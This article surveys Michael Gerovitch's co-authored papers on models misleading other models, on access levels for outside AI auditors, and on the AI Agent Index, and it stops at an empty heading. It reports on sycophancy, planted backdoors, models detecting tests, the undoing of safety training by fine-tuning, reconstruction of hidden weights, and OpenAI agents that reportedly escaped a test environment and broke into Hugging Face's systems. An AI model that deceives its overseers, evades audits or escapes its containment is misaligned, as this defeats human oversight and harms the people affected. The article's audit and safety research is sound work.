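# Michael Gerovitch on access for AI auditors, documenting AI agents, and lessons from security treaties

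## Gerovitch's career and an experiment on language models misled by other models

Michael Gerovitch is an early-career artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-wrote four papers on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's undated profile, *Michael Gerovitch*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a Master of Engineering, concentrating in AI, still in progress. Gerovitch's research at MIT covered interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), benchmarking and robustness. The profile also lists a technical internship on AI security at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a visiting researcher position at UC Berkeley.

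As an AI fellow at the University of Cambridge, Gerovitch worked on policies to protect the weights of leading American models from foreign theft and espionage. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its weights are numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why RAND, an American research institute, calls them an AI developer's "crown jewels".

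The most recent post in the profile is an internship with the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the US House Science Committee. The foundation's page *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* also lists this internship and includes Gerovitch in the fellowship's summer 2025 cohort.

Each of the four papers uses a different kind of evidence. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, ran a controlled experiment on whether language models can mislead one another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues from technical literature that outside auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. An audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of its development, against stated criteria. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) surveys deployed AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little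 human involvement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security agreements. Gerovitch did not lead the last three papers. He is seventeenth of the audit paper's 21 authors in the publication list of MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group.

### How the experiment worked

Language models can produce convincing explanations for wrong answers, and a second model that reads one may repeat the error. To measure how often this happens, Heitkoetter and colleagues took an existing exam with an answer key and had one model write false explanations for another to read. The same method works on any set of questions with known answers, so researchers don't have to create special tasks.

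The exam was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The experiment used questions on elementary mathematics and on high-school statistics, psychology and computer science. Each trial paired a question with one of its four options, right or wrong, and asked the model whether that answer was correct. The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). The code could also run GPT-4, but each call cost twenty times as much, which was more than the budget allowed.

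In the control condition, a model saw the question and answer and replied "true" or "false". In the test condition, a "deceiver" model wrote an explanation defending a wrong answer or attacking a correct one. An "evaluator" model, with no memory of its earlier reply, then read the explanation and gave its own verdict. In one example, the proposed answer to a question about the relationship between ethics and the law was that the two are virtually incompatible. The evaluator rightly rejected this answer at first, but accepted it after reading that ethics and law "serve two distinct purposes". Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself, for a total of sixteen pairings.

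Two quantities summarise the outcome. Capability is the share of verdicts a model $M$ gets right before it reads any explanation:

$$\text{capability}(M)=\tfrac12\big[C(M,\text{correct})+C(M,\text{incorrect})\big]$$

Here $C$ is the fraction of right verdicts, taken separately over the correct and the incorrect answers. Averaging the two halves means that a model which always replies "false" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The deception rate of a deceiver $D$ against $M$ is

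$$\text{deception rate}(D,M)=\tfrac12\big[S(M,D,\text{correct})+S(M,D,\text{incorrect})\big]$$

where $S$ is the fraction of initially right verdicts that turn wrong once $M$ has read $D$'s explanation. Verdicts that were wrong from the start do not enter it.

In an invented example, a model correctly judges 80 of 100 correct answers and 60 of 100 incorrect ones, so its capability is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. After reading the explanations, it changes its verdict on 48 of the 80 and 45 of the 60, so the deception rate is (0.60 + 0.75)/2 = 0.675. If it corrects none of its original mistakes, it now judges only 32 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones correctly, and its capability falls to (0.32 + 0.15)/2 = 0.235.

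### What the explanations did

GPT-3.5's actual score fell from near 70% to 20%, close to the drop in the invented example. Guessing would have scored 50%, so an explanation that only confused the model would have pulled its score down towards 50%. A score of 20% means that GPT-3.5 was mostly adopting the verdict it was shown.

The smaller Llama models ended lower still, but they had started close to the level of guessing. The paper's appendix reports how often two of them replied "true", and the capability figures follow by arithmetic:

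| | "True" on correct answers | "True" on incorrect answers | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, no explanation | 77.2% | 75.9% | 0.51 |
| Llama-2 7B, misleading explanation | 9.7% | 96.3% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 13B, no explanation | 47.2% | 35.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-2 13B, misleading explanation | 2.8% | 84.4% | 0.09 |

Before reading any explanation, the 7B model accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Many of its correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses, and abandoning a lucky guess is not losing a belief in any useful sense. Heitkoetter and colleagues list the low capability of the Llama-2 models as a limitation and suggest using easier questions or stronger models. This limitation matters most for their finding that explanations misled weaker evaluators more often.

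That finding is based on a correlation between an evaluator's capability and how often it was misled, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. With the deceiver held fixed, the correlation ranged from −0.44 for explanations by GPT-3.5 to −0.80 for those by Llama-2 70B. The pooled figure was −0.62. The direction is believable, but each figure comes from four evaluators tested on four subjects, and three of the evaluators belong to one family. The correlation therefore can't separate capability from other differences between GPT-3.5 and Llama-2.

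More capable deceivers at first appeared to mislead less, with a correlation of −0.87 between a deceiver's capability and its success. Heitkoetter and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3.5 refused more often. They labelled 480 explanations by hand, without knowing which model had written each, and removed those in which the model declined to argue for the wrong verdict. GPT-3.5 had refused in 15.8% of cases, and the Llama models in 4% to 6%. Without the refusals, the correlation shrank to −0.46 ± 0.26, which is weak evidence of any trend. When GPT-3.5 complied, it misled about as well as the others.

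### Whether the experiment measured deception

Heitkoetter and colleagues define deception as "misleading another agent to believe a falsehood". The experiment meets this definition, which requires only an effect on the reader. In ordinary use, the word also implies that the deceiver knows the truth or has something to gain, and the experiment tests for neither.

The experiment measures misleading text produced on instruction. When the proposed answer was wrong, the prompt told the writing model that the answer had "already been proven to be correct", that it need not check, and that it should explain why. When the answer was right, the prompt said it had been proven incorrect. The experimenters therefore supplied the falsehood, and the model wrote an explanation based on it. A model that believed the prompt would have produced the same text as one that recognized the falsehood, and Llama-2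 7B was in no position to recognize it because it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

Later work defines deception more narrowly. The scoring rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not count confident argument for a position as deception unless the model also fabricates something or uses deliberately misleading framing. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) separates lies that a prompt gives the model an incentive to tell from lies in reply to harmless prompts, and treats the latter as the less predictable danger. The 2024 experiment has no bearing on that danger because its evidence is about readers.

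Even there, a model could switch its verdict for reasons other than persuasion, such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever it is told. Heitkoetter and colleagues tested this with steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Another team had already computed sycophancy vectors for the two smaller Llama models. If sycophancy drove the switching, subtracting the vector should have made the models harder to mislead. The vector mainly changed which word the models chose. In control trials, where agreement with an explanation was not at issue, Llama-2 13B called correct answers "true" 93% of the time with the vector added and 8% with it subtracted. The 13B model did resist misleading explanations somewhat better with the vector subtracted, but a model that strongly favours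 "false" is naturally less likely to switch to "true". Heitkoetter and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right.

In a more informative check, they replaced the explanations with a bare assertion, either "this answer is correct" or "this answer is incorrect". The assertion misled Llama-2 7B more often than any model's explanation did. It misled GPT-3.5 much less often than a full explanation did, so the content of the argument accounted for some of the effect, at least for GPT-3.5.

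The comparison also partly addresses a flaw in the main design. The control prompt only asked whether the answer was correct. The test prompt told the evaluator that it was checking someone's work and that "the explanation justifies the answer", which was untrue whenever the explanation attacked a correct answer. Some of the fall from 70% to 20% may therefore come from the changed instructions. The bare-assertion trials kept the test instructions and replaced only the deceiver. GPT-3.5 was more accurate in those trials, so the instructions alone can't account for the whole drop.

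### Whether newer models resist

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are long out of date, so the percentages mainly show how models of that period behaved. The closest thing to a repeat is *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), which also used MMLU and had models write arguments for wrong answers. It had models choose among all the options instead of replying true or false, and challenged each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. Seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of those correct answers.

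OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers. GPT-3.5's fall from 70% to 20% implies that it abandoned about seven in ten or more. The two experiments differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but the improvement looks large. It is far from universal, since the 97.3% rate came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Averaged over models, the rate ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, which suggests that the subjects in the 2024 experiment, chosen for being objective, were among those where models are harder to mislead.

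The results for deceivers have reversed since 2024. GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of requests to write a wrong argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective wrong argument for each question from all seven models, and GPT-5.1 had written the largest share, 24.4%. The three models that were hardest to sway were also the most persuasive. The mild negative trend in 2024 depended heavily on GPT-3.5's refusals, and developers can train a refusal habit in or out. Refusing to write wrong arguments also doesn't protect a model from being misled by them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.3% of the requests to write them, but was misled by nearly all the ones it read.

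Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many current models do before they answer, so their figures are probably worse than a user would see. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. They found that turning it on cut successful persuasion towards wrong MMLU answers by 3.4 points on average, or 10.4 points when the message included the persuading model's own reasoning. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports a stronger effect on hard puzzles, where models at their maximum reasoning setting never adopted the wrong answer they were pushed towards.

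That study is also relevant to Llama-2's lucky guesses. With reasoning off, models that had stated the correct answer abandoned it in 3.0% of conversations when they could usually solve the puzzle, and in 38.6% when they usually could not. Being able to work out the answer again protected them far more than having already stated it. If this explanation is right, the weak evaluators of 2024 were easy to mislead mainly because they couldn't answer the questions themselves.

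More capable models are not always harder to mislead, though. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen3 family resisted misleading examples in a prompt less well than smaller ones, and that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56% on its test of resistance. In *Who Flips?*, however, the larger models of the closely related Qwen3.5 family were steadier. The most likely explanation is that training rewards skill at following examples, so a better model also follows bad examples better, but it can check an argument about a school exam question.

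The 2024 contrast between argument and assertion has also not held up as a general rule. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested three reasoning models on medical questions and found that all three adopted a wrong answer 10 to 27 points more often after a bare assertion than after fabricated evidence. An assertion's claimed source matters too. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) found that, in four models, an unverified claim about an expert's answer overturned 41.1% of previously correct answers, compared with 12.5% for a claim about the majority's answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a single conclusion, repeated to the same length as a persuader's reasoning, was slightly more persuasive than the reasoning itself (70.9% against 65.8%).

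Because wording matters this much, a single rate is a poor guide to how steady a model is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven leading models. They found that how the models ranked when messages asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to how they ranked when messages merely challenged them. They also object that a rate of changed answers counts models that correct themselves together with models that give in to pressure. The 2024 experiment avoids that confusion, because its explanations always argued for the wrong verdict and its deception rate counts only changes from right to wrong. But it has no trials with honest explanations, so a model that ignored every explanation would have earned a perfect score despite being unable to learn from a good one.

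## Why the authors say auditors need more than a system's outputs

The deception experiment's sycophancy test altered Llama-2's internal activity, which was possible because Meta had published the model's weights. OpenAI let outsiders do little more with GPT-3.5 than send it text and read the replies. Outside auditors of leading commercial models have mostly worked under the same restriction. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it prevents them from auditing properly.

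The paper reports no new experiment and lists 355 references. Its contributions statement lists Gerovitch, Qinyi Sun and Benjamin Bucknall as the main contributors on access levels and security safeguards, and among the main contributors to the discussion.

### What each level of access permits

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model:

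- the weights
- the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input
- the gradients, which show how a small change in any of these numbers would change the result
- the ability to fine-tune, or train the model further

Casper and colleagues add two terms of their own. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any white-box analysis indirectly without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

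| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions, handwritten attacks, trial-and-error search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients or made on activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study of internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
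| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of data, methods and source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The grey-box column is the least settled. The paper's definition of grey-box access can include activations, but in its table the auditor is assumed to see only probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box. Readers learn little from the label unless the auditor also lists what the access allowed. Casper and colleagues ask for this disclosure, and it is the easiest of their recommendations to follow.

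### The argument for deeper access

An auditor who finds a harmful output has proved that the system can produce one. An auditor who finds none has proved much less, because nobody can try every input. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss the failure is

$$P(\text{no failure found})=(1-p)^n$$

An auditor who runs 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. A service that answers a million queries a day would produce that failure about once a day. The formula also overstates the auditor's chance of finding a failure, because it assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. Attackers search for bad inputs on purpose, and a backdoor (a trigger someone planted during training) may respond only to one exact phrase.

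Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which small changes to an input would push the system towards failure, so the auditor doesn't have to guess. This clearly beats unguided search on image systems. Text is harder because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive on language models. They argue that the methods find different failures there. Black-box searches often produce natural sentences, while gradients can lead to strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to try.

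Attacks developed on open models have also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. This slightly weakens the case for access, since an auditor can use the gradients of a similar open model instead. Casper and colleagues consider this an indirect and inefficient substitute.

Auditors can also disturb a model's activations directly. If the model still behaves well, they can be more confident in it than if they had tested it only with difficult prompts. But this test can raise false alarms, because it may put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

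Internal analysis can also provide evidence that something is absent. In the paper's example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups, the model has no basis for treating them differently.

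A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the information. The probe may be too simple to detect how the model stores it, or the auditor may have examined the wrong layer or used too few conversations. A more basic problem with the example is that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. A model that can answer "what did I say my politics were?" must hold the answer somewhere, so a good probe will nearly always succeed on any capable model. To learn whether the information affects the replies, the auditor has to alter it inside the model and see what changes, or go back to comparing outputs.

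An auditor can also fine-tune a model to estimate what it could do if somebody removed its refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and several papers that Casper and colleagues cite found that a small number of new training examples could undo almost all of this safety training. The estimate matters most if the weights leak, the developer publishes them, or customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

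Development records help auditors trace a fault to its cause. If the records show that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers, the auditor knows which biases to look for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of internal tests also let auditors concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Auditors can also benefit from sharing information with the developer. After an audit by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the audit's design.

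### Safeguards against leaks

Deeper access gives auditors more to leak, so Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. Gerovitch's policy work at Cambridge concerned the theft of model weights.

The technical safeguard is a research interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. The auditor submits an analysis, and the interface returns the results. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked this way for one kind of operation. In another design, the auditor receives a mock model and mock data, develops tests on them, and submits the tests to run on the real model and data.

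Hiding the weights is not enough, though. Each layer of a neural network multiplies incoming activations by a matrix of weights, and Casper and colleagues warn that an interface which reveals these products may allow an auditor to reconstruct the matrix. Suppose a layer has the secret weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the auditor sees two sets of incoming activations with their products:

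$$W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\7\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\11\end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs differ only by 1 in the lower entry, so subtracting the first product from the second gives the right-hand column of $W$, $(-1, 4)$. Subtracting that column from the first product gives the left-hand column, $(2, 3)$. The auditor now has all four weights, although the developer shared none of them. The inputs must be independent. The product for $(2, 2)$ would have added nothing, because $(2, 2)$ is twice $(1, 1)$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, and 4,096 independent inputs would reveal them all.

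This complicates de facto white-box access. Recording the numbers that enter and leave a layer is ordinary interpretability work, so an interface that permitted every white-box analysis would permit it too. Either the interface withholds some results or the developer accepts some risk. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling developers' objections to particular requests, and they call the design of a secure and flexible interface an open problem. Even with grey-box access, Charnock and colleagues note, output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture.

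The physical safeguard is to have auditors examine the model in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they check. Auditors can work more freely there than through an interface, but they have to travel. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without some legal structure, companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality rules as firmly as they hold employees.

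Their example for the legal safeguards is financial auditing, where contracts restrict what auditors may disclose and American law limits their conflicts of interest. They argue that such rules could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to roughly the risk from a developer's own staff, who may be more likely to leak because AI companies recruit from one another. This argument is persuasive for know-how that people carry in their heads but less so for model weights, because a single copy gives away the whole model and every extra person with access adds to the risk.

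Auditors also need to keep their tests confidential, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluations must protect both auditors' and developers' confidential information.

Safeguards alone won't persuade developers to give auditors deeper access. The paper says that deeper audits would give developers credibility and show them what to fix, but could also expose weak performance or create legal liability. It warns that black-box audits may become the norm, and notes that Google lobbied the European Union in 2021 against access to source code. A weak audit can even do harm by giving the public unwarranted confidence in the system. Deeper access would not fix every problem, since a company that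 chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

### The case for black-box audits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines the minimum access an auditor needs. Training data, training methods and architecture don't determine how a model will behave, because developers can get very different models from the same ingredients. The trained model does reveal its behaviour, and querying it is the least intrusive way to observe that. Auditors can use the same queries on any system with the same kinds of input and output, so regulators can standardise an audit and repeat it after every update. Auditors can also test how a system responds to situations that have not yet arisen.

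Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. Let $g(f)$ measure how far a system $f$ exceeds a limit, so that it complies when $g(f)\le 0$. For a hiring tool that may select two groups at rates no more than $\eta$ apart,

$$g(f)=\big|\text{rate}_1(f)-\text{rate}_2(f)\big|-\eta$$

If the law presumes compliance, the auditor must gather the evidence that $g(f)>0$, and the developer does best by disclosing little. If the law presumes noncompliance, the developer must supply the evidence and benefits from being open. The access an auditor needs depends on what $g$ measures. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its measures are mostly rates, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access to estimate them.

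Cen and Alur's least convincing claim is that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. A developer could answer the auditor's queries with a different version of the system, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and they cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access for correcting faults. They disagree about what access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access necessary for rigour, while Cen and Alur consider full access to the development process often unnecessary.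 The literature in the first paper shows that deeper access helps with many questions, but not that every rigorous audit needs it. The hiring tool is a fair counterexample to that stronger claim.

### Experiments that varied the auditor's access

The most direct comparison of access levels on a single model is a 2025 "auditing game" by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data found it and the team limited to queries did not. This supports the case for access, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the weights, the data or the teams' skill.

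Goyal and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the defence of black-box audits, ran a more systematic test. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

Deeper access hardly mattered for estimating a gap between two groups in a classifier's predictions. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. That fits Cen and Alur's view, since the gap is a property of the outputs.

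By contrast, auditors with only black-box access did about as well as guessing when they had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the response to another input. Goyal and colleagues scored this task by how often the auditor ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the score stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor had. Access to the model's raw output score added 0.08, its last internal layer 0.06 and its first internal layer 0.05.

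The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). But a real auditor won't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, and on kinds absent from the training examples, even auditors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, down from 0.99 on the familiar kind. For one new kind, deeper access made detection worse, probably because the auditor had learned details specific to its training examples.

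"Full access" in this study meant access to the activations. Goyal and colleagues did not give their auditors gradients, fine-tuning or development records, which leaves much of Casper and colleagues' argument untested. Better auditing methods might also learn more from the same access.

### What auditors have received since 2024

In January 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading system was black-box, with at most limited documentation. By 2025, some evaluators could also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Charnock and colleagues found that access was still inconsistent and brief. Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box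 access as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Casper co-wrote both 2026 papers, so they do not independently confirm the 2024 complaint, but evaluators' own reports support it.

The broadest access on record was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In the paper's terms, this was black-box access with substantial outside-the-box information. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently during the process. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including which redactions it contested. The companies it assesses also give METR access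 to models for its other research.

An investigation in August 2026 showed how narrow on-site access can be. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Goyal and colleagues say that the investigators had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July.

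Federal testers in the United States also need companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does this testing, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would share its new voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models only with participating companies, so outsiders can't check what access the framework provides. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

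The European Union has gone further, at least in its written guidance. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for independent external evaluators with adequate access, including "as appropriate" activations, gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators should also receive relevant training data and past test results. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, around four times what the Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluators had. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

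The code does not define appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the result. Under the code, a developer can also go without external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified ones.

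## What the AI Agent Index recorded about deployed agents

Outside evaluators have mostly examined models, but companies increasingly sell agents, which combine a model with software that lets it plan, store information and use other programs. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 of these systems as they stood at the end of 2024. Gerovitch is the sixth of the paper's 15 authors. They read what developers had made public and asked the developers for corrections, but ran no tests of their own.

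### What counts as an agent

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of an AI agent, and Casper and colleagues don't propose one. They use four properties that Alan Chan and others described in 2023:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective.
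- **Long-term planning:** it works out an approach to a problem, makes a plan and carries it out step by step.

If someone asks a chatbot for a cheap flight to Rome in May, it suggests some options and the person books one. An agent picks the websites, compares the fares and pays, so a mistake can cost money before anyone reads its output.

All four properties come in degrees, and the Index required only a combination of them "to some significant degree". In practice, a system had to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web and summarise what it found.

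### How the authors built the Index

The AI Agent Index drew on a search for agents between August 2024 and January 2025 that covered the web, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists. A system had to be either a deployed product or open-source software that people could use competitively off the shelf. The index excluded language models on their own, toolkits for building agents, and tools that couldn't handle a diverse range of tasks. It also excluded OpenAI's Operator, which came out after the cutoff of 31 December 2024. The rules allowed exceptions, which were used only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner.

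The AI Agent Index describes each system in an agent card, a standard record with 33 fields covering basic information, the developer, the system's components, guardrails and oversight, evaluations, and connections to other software. Developers received the draft cards for their systems to correct, and 36% replied.

The AI Agent Index uses Magentic-One as its sample card, partly because Microsoft had documented that system well. Magentic-One carries out open-ended tasks on the web and in a user's files. An "Orchestrator" agent directs four others, which browse the web, handle files, write code and run commands. The system has full access to a file system and a web browser, and it can post online.

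Under guardrails, the card lists precautions that Microsoft recommends to users, such as running the system in an isolated container and having a human oversee it. Under monitoring and shutdown, it lists only logging, which helps people reconstruct a failure afterwards but doesn't stop one.

The evaluation fields list capability benchmark scores of 38% on GAIA, 32.8% on WebArena and 27.7% on AssistantBench. On safety, the card mentions ad hoc tests and quotes Microsoft's statement that they showed "no signs of jailbreak", meaning that nobody got the system to drop its restrictions. The card doesn't give the number of attacks Microsoft tried. All three fields on external testing contain "None".

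The card also misdates the system's announcement to 4 November 2023. Fourney (2024), in *Magentic-One*, announced it on Microsoft's site exactly a year later, and the card itself lists a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 as the default model. The error is harmless, but it appears in the only card printed in the paper, and the Index has over 2,200 fields, so others may also be wrong.

The AI Agent Index's card *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* names the US and UK AI safety institutes and METR as external testers. The form has one field for the scope, scale, access and methods of an external test, which makes it easy to leave out the access. On this card, the field lists only what the testers examined, such as biological and cyber capabilities, so a reader can't tell whether they had more than black-box access.

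### What the 67 cards add up to

| Recorded on the card | Systems out of 67 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specialises in software engineering or computer use | 50 | 74.6% |
| Public documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Developer in the United States | 45 | 67.2% |
| Public code | 33 | 49.3% |
| Public safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| Public results of external safety evaluations | 6 | 9.0% |
| Public results of internal safety evaluations | 5 | 7.5% |

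Developers published far more about what their agents could do than about how they had checked them. Most of the systems with formal, public safety testing came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nearly half of the systems with released code came from academic teams, which released the code for 16 of their 18 systems. Companies released the code for 17 of their 49 products, or about 35%.

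About half of the systems first appeared in the second half of 2024, and Casper and colleagues conclude that deployment was speeding up. The Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025) went further and described an "exponential rise in the number and capabilities of agents". Releases probably were speeding up, but these dates are weak evidence for it. The Index left out systems that were obsolete by the end of 2024, so recent ones would dominate it even if developers had released agents at a constant rate. It also didn't track capabilities over time.

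### What an empty field can mean

The safety figures count publications, not tests. Let $t$ be the share of systems whose developers ran safety evaluations, and $d$ the share of those developers who published the results. The Index observes only the product:

$$r=t\times d=\frac{5}{67}\approx 0.075$$

The AI Agent Index records "None" or "Unknown" whenever no information was found, so it doesn't show how many developers tested their agents without publishing the results. The share of testers that published could be 7.5% if every developer tested its agent, or half if only 15% did.

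The counts contain one hint that some developers tested their agents without publishing the results. Six systems had public external evaluations and only five had public internal ones, so at least one system had a public external evaluation but no public internal one. A developer that lets outsiders test its agent has very probably tested it too.

The AI Agent Index included only systems described in English, and few came from non-Western developers, which inflates the American share. Casper and colleagues suggest that governance efforts focused on the United States could have more leverage than efforts elsewhere, but that suggestion rests partly on the survey's limited coverage.

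Nearly two thirds of developers did not reply about their cards. A developer is more likely to point out a safety test missing from its card than one listed there by mistake, so the safety counts would probably be higher if more developers had replied.

The Index mostly leaves out systems that companies use only internally, and the public usually knows even less about those. For example, a catalogue of public products would not normally cover the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face.

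For a customer or a regulator, though, an unpublished test is not much better than no test, because they can't learn anything from it. The Index is good evidence that they had little information to rely on.

### Scores and policy suggestions

Casper and colleagues decided against scoring developers. They worried that companies would game a scorecard by publishing just enough, in a perfunctory way, to fill the fields. They offer policymakers four suggestions instead:

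- structured bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults
- systematic testing of agents, coordinated by governance bodies and academic labs
- official indices of agents, run by regulators or standard-setting bodies
- the inclusion of those indices in wider registries of AI models

The cards support the general case for disclosure but do not help in choosing among the four options. Bounties and coordinated testing would produce new evidence about safety. An official index would have the same empty fields unless developers had some duty to fill them.

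### The 2025 edition

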